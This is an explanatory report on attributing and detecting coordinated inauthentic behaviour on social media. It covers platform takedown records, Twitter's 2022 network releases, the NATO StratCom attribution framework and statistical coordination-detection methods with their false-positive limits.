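*Hoodwinked* (2020), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation in London, called the policy "still somewhat cloaked in mystery". Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has since changed the wording several times. The current rule, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators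 mainly seek to manipulate public debate.

Meta also changed what it means by foreign interference. The term used to cover operations on behalf of a foreign or government actor, and now covers operations whose operators are in a different country from their audience. A platform can establish where operators are more easily than who they work for, but the new definition can give odd results. It covers a local party that hires a firm abroad but not a foreign government that pays people inside the target country, although that government's network can still break the general rule.

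The definition does not mention automation or AI, so a removal under this rule does not show whether the accounts were bots, who directed them, or whether a machine wrote the posts.

### What a platform's records can show

To apply such a rule, a platform has to find out which accounts belong together. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, said in First Draft's *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns* that influence operations leave fewer technical traces than hacking. The operators use the platform's ordinary functions, so there is no malware to analyse, and the companies hold almost all the technical data that does exist.

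DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, lists the main records that platforms had and outside researchers lacked: IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections between accounts. Each of these can have an innocent explanation or be misleading.

| Record | What it can show | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | The network, and often the country, from which someone logged in | A rented server, a hacked computer, or a connection that many people share |
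| Login and posting times | Regular shifts and a likely time zone | Scheduling software, night work, or another country in the same time zone |
| Device | One phone or computer controls many accounts | An agency with honest clients, a shared computer or a resold phone |
| Links between accounts | The same administrators, contact details or means of payment | Freelancers who work for several groups, or an account that changed hands |

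Facebook's investigators did not consider the owner of an IP address enough to identify an operator, because operators often use commercial servers or other people's hacked computers. Working hours can reveal more. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes a network that posted mainly in Arabic, Farsi and Russian, but during business hours on the US East Coast. Office work in the United States is a natural explanation, but Toronto and Lima share that time zone in winter, so the hours alone would not establish the country.

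Bulk production makes an account's early history less informative. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers were probably letting them age for later use. If the makers sold such accounts to an operator in another country, the registration records would lead to Pakistan, and only later logins might lead to the buyer.

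Several records together can make it nearly certain that the same person or group controls a set of accounts, for instance when forty accounts log in from one phone and all use the same password-recovery number. But, as with the accounts that praised a mayor from one office, such records would not identify the client.

### Why Facebook declined to name an operator in 2018

In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour without naming anyone. Stamos, who was still at the company, explained that investigators first try to link such activity to the people running it, and then to a sponsor, such as a political organisation or a state.

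He considered four kinds of evidence. The first was political motive. He thought a company should not comment on this because it lacks the intelligence needed to judge a state's aims. The second was coordination with known actors. An Internet Research Agency account had been an administrator of one of the Pages, but Facebook had also seen authentic political groups interact with the agency's content.

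The third was technique. Some of the methods resembled the agency's, but Facebook and others had described those publicly, so another group could have copied them. The fourth was technical forensics, the digital traces the operators had left, which were too weak for a confident attribution. Facebook passed these traces to US law enforcement, which had other information. The operators might have been the agency, after learning to hide better, or somebody else.

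The company could still remove the accounts, because its rule did not require it to know who was behind them. Its director of security, Chad Greene, said it also hurried because an event was approaching. A platform may therefore remove accounts before investigators have finished, and it needs less evidence to remove them than to name their operator.

Even a known operator may have an unclear relationship with a government. Stamos used a ten-step scale that the scholar Jason Healey had devised for cyberattacks. It runs from "state-prohibited", where a government tries to stop an attack from its territory, to "state-integrated", where the attackers are part of the government's own forces. Facebook placed the hackers of Russian military intelligence in the "state-integrated" category. It was confident that the Internet Research Agency had run the other campaign, but said that most people placed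 the agency between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered", which is a wide range.

Platforms also gave a country of origin, but no organisation, for the network that kept American office hours. When researchers first described it in August 2022, Meta said it originated in the United States, and Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as its presumptive countries of origin. Nobody identified the operator, according to The Washington Times (2022). By November, Meta was reporting takedowns of operations with links to the US government, as Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 11/28* noted. Such links don't establish whether officials ran the accounts or paid a contractor to run them.

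### Six networks that Twitter released in October 2022

Twitter let outsiders examine its takedowns more fully than most platforms did. On 26 October 2022 it gave a consortium of researchers the posts of six networks that had commented on the US midterm elections. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) analysed the posts for the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of research organisations, in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*.

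| Network | Twitter's technical signals | Accounts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes, a supposed progressive advocacy group, and others | Iran | 5 | 5,832 |
| EvenPolitics, mostly liberal personas around a news website | Iran | 37 | 109,410 |
| "Follow Back Resistance", mostly anti-Trump personas | Iran and Israel | 16 | 24,579 |
| Supposed Floridians opposed to Senator Marco Rubio | China | 3 | 396 |
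| Mostly pro-Trump personas | China | 22 | 255,604 |
| Pro-China accounts, mostly on other subjects | Hong Kong and Singapore | 1,872 | 310,043 |

Together the networks posted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, or 84%, got no likes. This is good evidence that most of the work was wasted, but the figure may overstate the failure because some accounts mainly retweeted other people, and Twitter credited likes on a retweet to the original author. Results also differed between networks. The 16 accounts of the "Follow Back Resistance" network collected about 1.36 million likes, an average of 55 per tweet, while the pro-Trump personas averaged about two. One Follow Back Resistance persona had more than 24,000 followers.

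All six networks presented themselves as American, and some of Twitter's technical signals also pointed to the United States. Twitter thought other signals revealed an origin in Iran or China. DiResta and her co-authors could not check this because Twitter did not share the signals. They warned that a sophisticated operator can manipulate indicators of location, and that location is not firm evidence that a state is involved.

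The profile pictures of the three supposed Floridians appeared elsewhere online, including on Ukrainian dating sites, which confirmed a good deal of the deception. Whoever ran one of these accounts asked local organisers how to join a protest for abortion rights, then said they had to go on a business trip and asked for something to do online. An honest person could have written those messages, but the use of someone else's picture makes that less likely.

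The outside researchers also found connections that were not in Twitter's data. One of the Florida accounts had posted nearly the same text and image as a Facebook Page, about 19 hours before the Page did. Meta removed that Page in a separate takedown. Counting only likes on Twitter would have missed much of the 10Votes persona's influence. The persona also had accounts on TikTok and Reddit, and appeared to moderate a political forum on Reddit. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a television station in Washington quoted one of its tweets.

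The evidence for which country was behind the accounts was much weaker. Twenty of the 37 EvenPolitics accounts shared articles from one website, which had copied many of them from newspapers such as the *Guardian*. This supports the view that the same people ran the accounts. The security company Mandiant had already judged, with low confidence, that the operation served Iranian political interests. But the site had also copied articles that supported the women's rights protests in Iran, which is hard to reconcile with that judgment. The operators may have wanted the site to look like an ordinary liberal one, or they may have copied articles without much thought.

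Not all the starting points were independent either. Twitter's investigation of 10Votes began with a tip from another company, and government partners had flagged the "Follow Back Resistance" accounts. To compare the networks with earlier Iranian and Chinese operations, the outside researchers relied on existing attributions, many of which platforms had made from private data. DiResta and colleagues confirmed that the accounts were deceptive and found content that fitted Twitter's attributions, but they could not establish from public data which organisation employed the people behind the accounts.

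### The NATO StratCom framework

Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and its partners have tried to make attribution more systematic. In 2022, they and a centre for countering hybrid threats published a framework in which investigators collect three types of evidence and record where each item came from. Smith and colleagues tested it in January 2026 on Russian campaigns against Ukraine.

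| Evidence | Open sources | Proprietary sources | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: traces of equipment, accounts and money | Website registrations, IP addresses, business ties | A platform's internal records | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural: how the operation works | Patterns of posting, sharing and following | The same patterns in fuller platform data | Intercepts and human informants |
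| Contextual: what it says, when and to whom | Narratives, language, timing, who benefits | Earlier takedowns with suspected links | Secret political assessments |

The investigator begins with technical evidence, which varies greatly in value. One website the centre examined, fondfbr.ru, shared a server with about 1,700 other sites and used free security certificates that it renewed about every 90 days. Smith and colleagues treat these as weak signs of concealment, but they are very weak, because the provider's certificates expired after 90 days and huge numbers of honest sites used them. The site's public association with Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Internet Research Agency, is much more informative.

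After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at ISD looked for websites that RT was using to get around the ban. They counted a site only if it matched known RT sites on at least two technical indicators, such as an IP address and the code of the Google Analytics account used to measure traffic. Some of the sites also used RT's own nameservers, the computers that direct visitors to a site.

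The behavioural evidence includes a case in which at least 17 outlets published a false story that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other. Some cited a Russian propagandist's Telegram channel, directly or through another outlet. But the news agency TASS had published the story before it appeared on his channel, so the story must have originated elsewhere.

Investigators can describe behaviour consistently using DISARM, an open catalogue of about 391 behaviours seen in influence operations. Each has a code, such as T0086.003 for a crudely edited image. Smith and colleagues applied the codes to a campaign that used forged billboards and a fake BBC video to claim that Poland planned to annex western Ukraine. Shared codes make cases from different organisations easier to compare, but a match is weak evidence of who was responsible, because the catalogue is public and many operators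 use the same methods.

Coding posts by hand is also slow. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) gave the work to AI agents. An agent picks a behaviour from the DISARM catalogue, such as flooding a discussion with posts, writes down what the data should look like if that behaviour occurred, and runs database queries to check. It scores the result from 0 to 10, and a later step splits the findings into single claims and tests them against labelled accounts.

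The agents found more than 30 Russian bot accounts that human analysts had missed in Telegram comments from before Moldova's 2025 election. Their other test is less realistic, because about 80% of its accounts came from Chinese operations. The labels for those accounts were Twitter's takedown decisions, so agreement with them cannot show whether Twitter was right.

Contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and its intended audience. It is the most open to interpretation of the three types of evidence, since a message can serve a government's interests without the government being involved. Investigators also consider whether publishing an attribution would be lawful, proportionate and safe. A government may withhold an attribution to protect an informant, and a small research group may do so for fear of a lawsuit.

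Finally, the investigator states a level of confidence. Smith and colleagues compare several scales and divide them into five bands: very low (below 20%), low (20–39%), moderate (40–59%), high (60–79%) and very high (80% or more). They recommend a separate level for each claim, because an analyst may be sure about an official account but unsure about the anonymous ones that repeat it. They also adopt Healey's scale to express how closely a state was involved.

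### Testing one attribution against its rivals

The centre's most detailed case concerns posts about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts from Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications worked with the company Osavul to examine more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023, and identified 86 incidents, each with at least six messages on one theme. Smith and colleagues concluded that the operation was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. They described their confidence as high and put it at 80% or more, a level labelled very high on their own scale.

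The technical evidence included groups of Telegram channels that reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Many posts led back to a channel called Politika Strany, and some of the channels that forwarded them imitated local Ukrainian media. The behavioural evidence included 19 nearly identical comments that 11 accounts left under Ukrainian news outlets' posts. The comments matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia. The contextual evidence was that the messages resembled Russian state propaganda and surged after President Zelensky visited the United States in December 2023.

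How much each item supports the conclusion depends on a ratio:

P(evidence | Russian state direction) / P(evidence | rival explanation)

If the ratio is close to 1, the evidence does not help to choose between the two explanations. The matching comments are nearly impossible to explain as independent complaints, so the ratio against that explanation is very high. The ratio against a volunteer campaign is much lower, because Digital Army of Russia distributes its templates to anyone who reads the channel, and volunteers who paste them would leave the same comments as paid staff.

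The resemblance to Russian propaganda is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysts had classed incidents as pro-Kremlin by their narratives and the channels that shared them, so the incidents they selected were bound to resemble Kremlin narratives. Corruption is also a leading concern among Ukrainians, and a visit to Washington would prompt real critics to post too.

Someone might also have planted evidence to make Russia look responsible. A Ukrainian official facing a true accusation, for instance, would benefit if it appeared to come from Moscow, and copying a public template into a few comments would take almost no effort. Planting could explain some items, but it is a poor explanation for all of them, because faking the whole operation would be far harder. By the analysts' count, 418 of the sources had links to earlier information operations and 462 had direct affiliations with Russia.

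The items of evidence in the RT case also differ in how hard they are to forge. Anyone can copy RT's Google Analytics code from the source of its web pages and paste it into another site. But only someone who controls RT's nameservers can set them up to work for another site, so a forger would need RT's cooperation or a successful hack.

Hired intermediaries are a more serious problem for the corruption case. A firm that runs Telegram channels could work for a Russian ministry one month and a Ukrainian businessman with a grudge the next, and its channels, timing and methods would look much the same. Meta now describes influence operations that hire freelancers and contractors across borders, so this is an ordinary arrangement. To tell the clients apart, an investigator would need contracts, payments or instructions, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had none.

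By their own account, a "state-coordinated" finding usually depends on such private evidence. The public evidence strongly supports a coordinated, pro-Russian operation. It also supports state encouragement, because Russian state media repeated the claims, and gives some support to "state-shaped", because the messages changed along with official rhetoric. It does not establish that the operation was state-coordinated. Another reason to want outside confirmation is that the centre wrote the report with a Ukrainian government body, which supplied most of the data.

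### What investigators can learn from seized servers

Police and prosecutors can sometimes obtain the missing records. In the US Justice Department's July 2024 case against a Russian operation, the operators ran their own email servers on the two seized domains and used addresses there to register the fake accounts. Sharing a private email domain is much better evidence that accounts are under common control than posting similar content, because normally only the people who run the domain can create addresses on it.

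The department also described an organisation behind the accounts. According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief of RT led the development of the software from early 2022. It said that in early 2023 an officer of Russia's Federal Security Service set up a private intelligence organisation, whose members included RT employees, with the approval and financial support of the Russian presidential administration. If this is accurate, the operation belongs near the top of Healey's scale.

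The software, called Meliorator, used AI to create personas in bulk. According to an advisory by American, Canadian and Dutch agencies, it also gave each persona an IP address that matched its supposed location. To an investigator at X who looked only at IP addresses, the supposedly American personas would have appeared to log in from the United States.

The public still has to take much of this on trust, because the department published sworn statements but not the full records behind them. A judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant, a much lower standard than proof at a trial, and nobody appeared for the other side to dispute the evidence.

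### What platforms still publish, and who can check it

Twitter's October 2022 release came near the end of a fairly open period. Between October 2018 and early 2022, the company had published 37 datasets from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million posts, according to X. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, produced more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Its staff could disagree with a platform's description of a network or find that an alarming network had no audience.

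Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after the October release. Within months, DiResta recounts, congressional investigators and others were portraying contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship scheme, and cooperation collapsed. Before the observatory closed under political pressure, its researchers had found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 with links to China. DiResta is defending her own work, but outsiders can no longer examine X's takedowns as they once did. When X announced a large network of suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026, it gave few details.

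Meta still publishes its findings, though less often. According to its list of announcements, it issued monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour in 2020 and 2021 and moved to quarterly threat reports in 2022. In 2026 it published two reports, in March and August, both of which also cover other threats such as fraud and spyware. Meta says on its policy page that the reports do not include every network it removes.

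Meta's August 2026 report contains case studies of operations from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Meta has now found networks from 81 countries. According to Meta, the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation, have moved from one large campaign to several smaller ones, aimed separately at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Investigators have less to compare when campaigns are smaller and use different methods.

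Meta posts threat indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Outsiders can use them to search for the same operation elsewhere, but not to repeat Meta's analysis of logins and devices. Companies also still share leads with each other, which helps them find an operation's accounts on several services. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network that Meta found after a tip from Google and linked to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported.

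Researchers have also lost tools for studying public posts. Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Smith and colleagues want platforms to let vetted investigators query internal records inside a secure system, without taking copies away.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data. The regulator checks their independence, security arrangements and need for the data before it sends a request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

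The European Commission has had to enforce even the part about public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Access to private data could eventually let outsiders check some of the signals that Twitter withheld in 2022. But the law limits this access to research on systemic risks in the EU, so a study of an operation aimed only at voters in Brazil or Taiwan would probably not qualify.

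## Finding coordination, and separating it from genuine crowds

Outsiders cannot see logins or devices, but they can compare what accounts do in public. Between about 2018 and 2020, many researchers stopped scoring accounts one at a time and began to study groups. Someone who runs thirty personas by hand can make each one look ordinary, but will find it harder to make them look unrelated. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of several accounts passing the same names around, which is unlikely to happen by accident, even though it is normal for a single user to change names.

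Pacheco and colleagues, who worked at the Indiana University observatory that ran Botometer, presented the new approach as a complement to scoring single accounts. In *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey of 125 papers, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) report that research on coordination sped up after Facebook began to publicise its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour in 2018.

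### From shared links to clusters

The standard method starts with a guess about what independent users would be unlikely to have in common, such as the links, images or hashtags they use, the posts they retweet, or the times they post. The researcher drops accounts with too little activity to judge, then counts how often each remaining account used each item.

Two accounts that share a story from a national newspaper have little in common, because thousands of others share it too. Researchers therefore give rare items more weight, usually with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula borrowed from text search. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use, the weight of item j for account a is

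x(a, j) = c(a, j) · ln(1 + N / n(j))

Here c(a, j) counts how often the account used the item, n(j) counts the accounts that used it at least once, and N is the total number of accounts. Each account now has a list of weights. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

s(a, b) = Σ x(a, j) · x(b, j) / (√Σ x(a, j)² · √Σ x(b, j)²)

The sums run over all items. The result is 0 for accounts with no item in common and 1 for accounts with the same items in the same proportions.

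Suppose 1,000 accounts post links about the planned dam, among them Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight per use | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper story | 500 | 1.10 | 4 times | once | 4 times |
| Blog post on fish ladders | 5 | 5.30 | once | once | never |
| Blog post on a 1962 flood | 10 | 4.62 | once | once | never |
| Photo page of the valley | 10 | 4.62 | never | never | once |

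By raw counts, Ana is more similar to Carla (0.91) than to Ben (0.82), because she and Carla each posted the newspaper story four times. With the weights, the top of the fraction for Ana and Ben is 4.83 + 28.13 + 21.30 = 54.25, allowing for rounding. The lengths of their lists are 8.29 and 7.12, so their similarity is 54.25 / (8.29 × 7.12) = 0.92. The weighted similarity falls to 0.37 for Ana and Carla, and is 0.11 for Ben and Carla.

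The researcher then draws a tie between each pair of similar accounts, keeps only the unusually strong ties, and looks for clusters. In the simplest version, a cluster is any set of accounts connected by the remaining ties. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that someone read the posts in each cluster, because the calculation does not show whether a group is malicious or automated. Ana and Ben may be one person with two accounts, or two anglers who read the same blog.

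### Five searches on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five sets of Twitter data, with a different trace each time.

| Trace | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | 54 million records of requests to Botometer | 7,879 accounts linked by shared names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 2,945 accounts | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
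| Order of hashtags before and after the 2018 US midterms | Original tweets, October to December 2018 | 1,809 accounts in 617 daily instances |
| Retweets about the White Helmets | 11,669 accounts | Separate clusters for and against the group |
| Posting times in talk about cryptocurrencies | 887,239 accounts | Groups promoting particular coins, and much unrelated spam |

The shared names produced the clearest evidence of deception. Six accounts rotated through seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising political donations from both sides, which is hard to explain innocently.

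The results of the hashtag search are more ambiguous. Pacheco and colleagues assumed that two independent users would rarely post the same five or more hashtags in the same order on one day. Their largest cluster on 22 October 2018 had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump from its users' accounts whenever someone died from gun violence. These accounts were certainly coordinated and partly automated, but their owners had presumably installed the app because they agreed with its message. One of the smallest clusters was a pair of accounts that shared an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates.

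Pacheco and colleagues compared posts in the cryptocurrency data in 30-minute intervals. Many of the accounts that posted in sync were advertising things unrelated to cryptocurrencies, so the method had found real coordination that the researchers were not looking for.

Pacheco and colleagues also looked up bot scores for three of the searches. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to score high, but in two of the three searches, most coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. These scores are rough evidence because Botometer makes errors, but they suggest that searching only for bots would have missed many of the groups.

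### Degrees of coordination in the 2019 UK election

A weakness of a cut-off such as "the strongest 1% of ties" is that every collection of accounts has a strongest 1%. Cinelli and colleagues used this cut-off on tweets about the 2019 UK general election and treated the accounts joined by those ties as coordinated, so they would have labelled some accounts as coordinated in any election.

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, had used the same data to measure coordination as a matter of degree. They collected 11,264,820 tweets by 1,179,659 users in the month before the vote, then selected the 1% of users who retweeted most. These 10,782 users had posted 39% of the tweets. Nizzoli and colleagues compared their retweets using TF-IDF and cosine similarity, and applied a statistical filter that keeps both weak and strong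 ties if they are meaningful for the accounts involved.

That left 276,775 ties. Nizzoli and colleagues removed the weakest ties, looked for clusters among the rest, and repeated this with progressively stronger ties until none remained. The longer a group held together, the higher its degree of coordination. A group that reaches 0.9 on this scale is still there when only the strongest 10% of ties are left.

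Nizzoli and colleagues found seven communities. The four large ones were Conservative supporters, Labour supporters, Scottish National Party supporters, and people urging tactical votes against the Conservatives. Of the three small ones, one campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, another opposed a retrospective tax called the loan charge, and the third attacked Labour over antisemitism. The small groups were the most coordinated, with coordination of about 0.9 for the loan charge campaigners and about 0.8 for the pension campaigners. The main parties' communities had a tightly coordinated core surrounded by many loosely connected supporters.

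A single strict threshold would have hidden most of this. When Nizzoli and colleagues kept only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, six ties remained in the data for the whole election.

The pension campaigners, people with a grievance, ranked highest for coordination, which counts against treating strong coordination as a warning sign. Twitter was also less likely to have suspended the more coordinated accounts among them, which Nizzoli and colleagues read as a possible sign of a genuine grassroots movement. That is reasonable but weak evidence, since Twitter may have overlooked some fake accounts. Nizzoli and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination.

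### Building a comparison with chance

Two very active accounts will share many of the same items even if they have never heard of each other. To estimate how much similarity to expect, researchers build a null model, a version of the data in which nobody coordinates.

Silva and colleagues start with a list in which each row records one use of an item, with the account in one column and the item in the other. They leave the accounts in place and shuffle the items. Every account stays as active as before and every link stays as popular, but who shared what is now random. A full shuffle for every comparison would take too much computing, so they approximate it with random draws from the list. The p-value of a pair is

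p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

where B is the number of random comparisons, here 100,000, and β is the number in which the similarity is at least as high as in the real data. If 499 random comparisons reach the real similarity, p is 0.005.

The similarity two accounts would show by chance depends heavily on how active they are. In data on a Cuban operation, the median similarity expected from random sharing was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500. Silva and colleagues describe two pairs that a fixed threshold would treat alike, because both had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair was less similar than random sharing would usually make it, with a p-value above 0.9.

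Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and about 500,000 of these would have p-values below 0.01 by chance, so a small p-value does not mean that a pair is probably coordinated. Silva and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from retweets, hashtags and links, and then from all of an account's partners, to rank accounts by suspicion. They do not claim that the final score is a probability.

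They tested this ranking on nine operations that platforms had identified, together with control accounts that had posted on related topics and dates. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It separated a Venezuelan operation from the control accounts almost perfectly. For one Iranian operation the AUC was 0.34, so the control accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

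Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, apply the same idea to timing. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they measure the average gap between the accounts' actions and compare it with the gaps in 100 versions of the data with randomised times. There are several reasonable ways to randomise the times, and they tried four on 26 operations. Most of their 199 cases consist of one type of action in one operation.

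| What the randomised version preserves | What can still look suspicious | Cases classed as easy to detect |
|---|---|---|
| The period in which anyone took that type of action | Shared daily habits, reactions to news | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | Shared daily habits, reactions to news | 81% |
| The dates of each account's actions and its usual hours | Reactions to news | 54% |
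| The times at which each item was popular | Shared daily habits | 36% |

Every row covers the same operations. An investigator who chose the first version would conclude that most of them were easy to find, while one who chose the last would conclude the opposite. No version accounts for both daily habits and popular items.

Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how strong the signal must be for a group to stand out. They give each pair the score −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for independent accounts. If a group of k accounts hides among n, one standard test detects it when the group's average score exceeds

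√n / (k − 1)

To be detected among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1 (a typical p-value of about 0.14), while a group of 21 needs an average of 5 (a typical p-value of about 0.0025). This test can therefore find small operations only if they are far more synchronised than large ones. The formula also assumes that all pairs outside the group are independent, which is not true of real crowds.

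### How genuine crowds beat the comparison

Shuffling corrects for how active people are and how popular items are, but it treats people as if they picked items at random from one common pool. In practice, friends, interests and recommendations influence what people pick.

The statistical test flagged the pension campaigners because they really were coordinated. If organisers send 200 members a list of links, the members will share the same rare links far more often than chance predicts. The result is correct, but it isn't evidence about whether the members are honest.

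Thousands of fans of the same singer may all share an interview with an obscure provincial radio station without anyone organising them. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their null model does not account for topics and communities, so the overlap detected with it may reflect shared interests rather than coordination.

When someone writes a good joke about a politician, hundreds of people may post it as their own within hours, producing identical text. Pacheco and colleagues mention that share buttons on news websites also produce identical messages, because they fill in the same words for everyone.

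News makes people act at the same moment, which can make genuine users look coordinated. When Iannucci and colleagues allowed for each account's usual hours, the genuine control accounts still scored slightly too high in all 71 cases that involved replies to a post, reposts of a post, or links. Allowing for each item's popularity fixed this, but it also removed all trace of coordination in half of the cases. This was partly because the data contained only a sample of genuine users, so many posts and links had just two sharers and there was nothing to compare them with.

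Ranking algorithms may be the hardest cause to rule out from public data. Suppose a platform recommends an obscure video to 300 people because they all watched similar ones, and most of them share it within the hour. The video is rare in the data as a whole, so TF-IDF gives it a high weight, and the sharing is fast enough to look synchronised. Only the platform knows that it recommended the video to all 300 people, and none of the null models above accounts for recommendations.

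A dense cluster of accounts is poor evidence of an operation, even when it is highly statistically significant. Iannucci and colleagues found a group denser than expected by chance in almost every case, even where their method failed to find the operation. When they combined all types of action, most of the accounts in the group they picked out were genuine, and typically only 4% to 22% belonged to the operation, depending on the null model.

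### Why authenticity is harder to measure

Cinelli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had made good progress in detecting coordination but only limited progress in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination. In the survey by Mannocci and colleagues, studies that measured authenticity most often used a bot score, which may explain the limited progress, since people run many deceptive accounts by hand and some bots deceive nobody. A few studies looked for similar usernames or bursts of new accounts.

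Mannocci and colleagues classified the studies by the kind of coordination they examined and found none on authentic, spontaneous and harmless coordination. Most were about organised deception, so nobody has a good estimate of how often these methods flag ordinary crowds.

Some cases would be hard to label even with full information. In June 2020, many teenagers used TikTok to organise mass reservations for a Trump rally in Tulsa, with no intention of going. They deceived the campaign about attendance, but Facebook's head of security said his company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because it involved no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit coordinated purchases of shares in the retailer GameStop without central direction. They were trying to move a market but were largely open about it.

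Sincere people also join campaigns that an operator has started or encouraged. Mannocci and colleagues distinguish operations that mobilise an existing community from those that build a new one under central control. The first kind may consist largely of real supporters, whose retweets look the same as those of paid personas.

Pacheco and colleagues treated accounts as suspicious if they retweeted many of the same posts about the White Helmets, and their manual check confirmed that almost all the accounts in the resulting clusters were coordinated. But Starbird and colleagues found that most of the core accounts attacking the White Helmets seemed to belong to sincere activists, and similarity scores cannot pick out any operators among them.

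To study how coordinated accounts draw in other people, Cinelli and colleagues reconstructed the retweet chains of 49,331 election tweets that these accounts had shared but not written. On average, coordinated accounts retweeted sooner, sat closer to the start of the chain, and brought in slightly more people than other accounts did. An operator trying to start a trend would want this pattern, but keen party members also behave this way when they have switched on notifications for their leader's tweets. Many of the coordinated accounts in this election probably belonged to such members.

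### Tests on genuine communities

Many early tests compared operations with randomly chosen users, which made the tests too easy because random users have little to do with each other. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) used more demanding controls. It combined data on ten operations that Twitter had exposed with tweets from the accounts of 527 members of the US Congress, 568 British MPs, 818 security researchers and 543 random users.

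For each day, they built six networks. One linked accounts that retweeted each other. The other five linked accounts that posted the same text, hashtag, link or mention, or retweeted the same accounts, within a minute of each other. They described each network with seven numbers, such as its number of ties and the size of its largest cluster, and trained a random forest on the resulting 42 features to classify whether a community's activity came from an operation. The table gives the results for activity combined over a week, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

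| Test | Operations to genuine communities | Flags that were right | Operations caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the forest had trained on | 5 to 15 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.98 |
| New groups | 5 to 15 | 60.2% | 87.7% | 0.71 |
| New groups, operations rarer | 2 to 18 | 28.3% | 71.5% | 0.40 |

The first row shows that the forest could recognise operations from its training data. It performed much worse on new operations, which are what investigators usually face. The last two rows imply that it wrongly flagged very roughly 20% to 30% of the genuine activity. Even at 20%, if operations made up 1% of all activity, only about 4% of flags would be correct.

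Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the random forest most often misclassified a genuine community as an operation. On two, members of Congress were responding to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency. On another, British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. On the other seven, there was little coordinated activity and no obvious cause for the errors. The control groups included no protest movements or fan clubs, which might have produced even more false positives.

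Iannucci and colleagues reported better results in 2026. Their best method, which used reposts of the same post, had a median F1 of 0.62 across the 26 operations. The best of 20 earlier methods had reached 0.39 on these operations. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and Iannucci and colleagues gave their method information no investigator would have, the number of accounts from the operation to look for.

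Iannucci and colleagues got their best results from the simplest null models, which ignore daily habits and viral posts. They suspect this is because of how other researchers assembled the data. Those researchers chose control accounts that had used an operation's hashtags on the same dates as the operation, and collected at most 100 posts from each account on those dates. The sampling alone may therefore make the control accounts' timing differ from the operation's. Another possibility is that platforms mainly catch operations that make little effort to hide, so better-hidden ones never enter the data.

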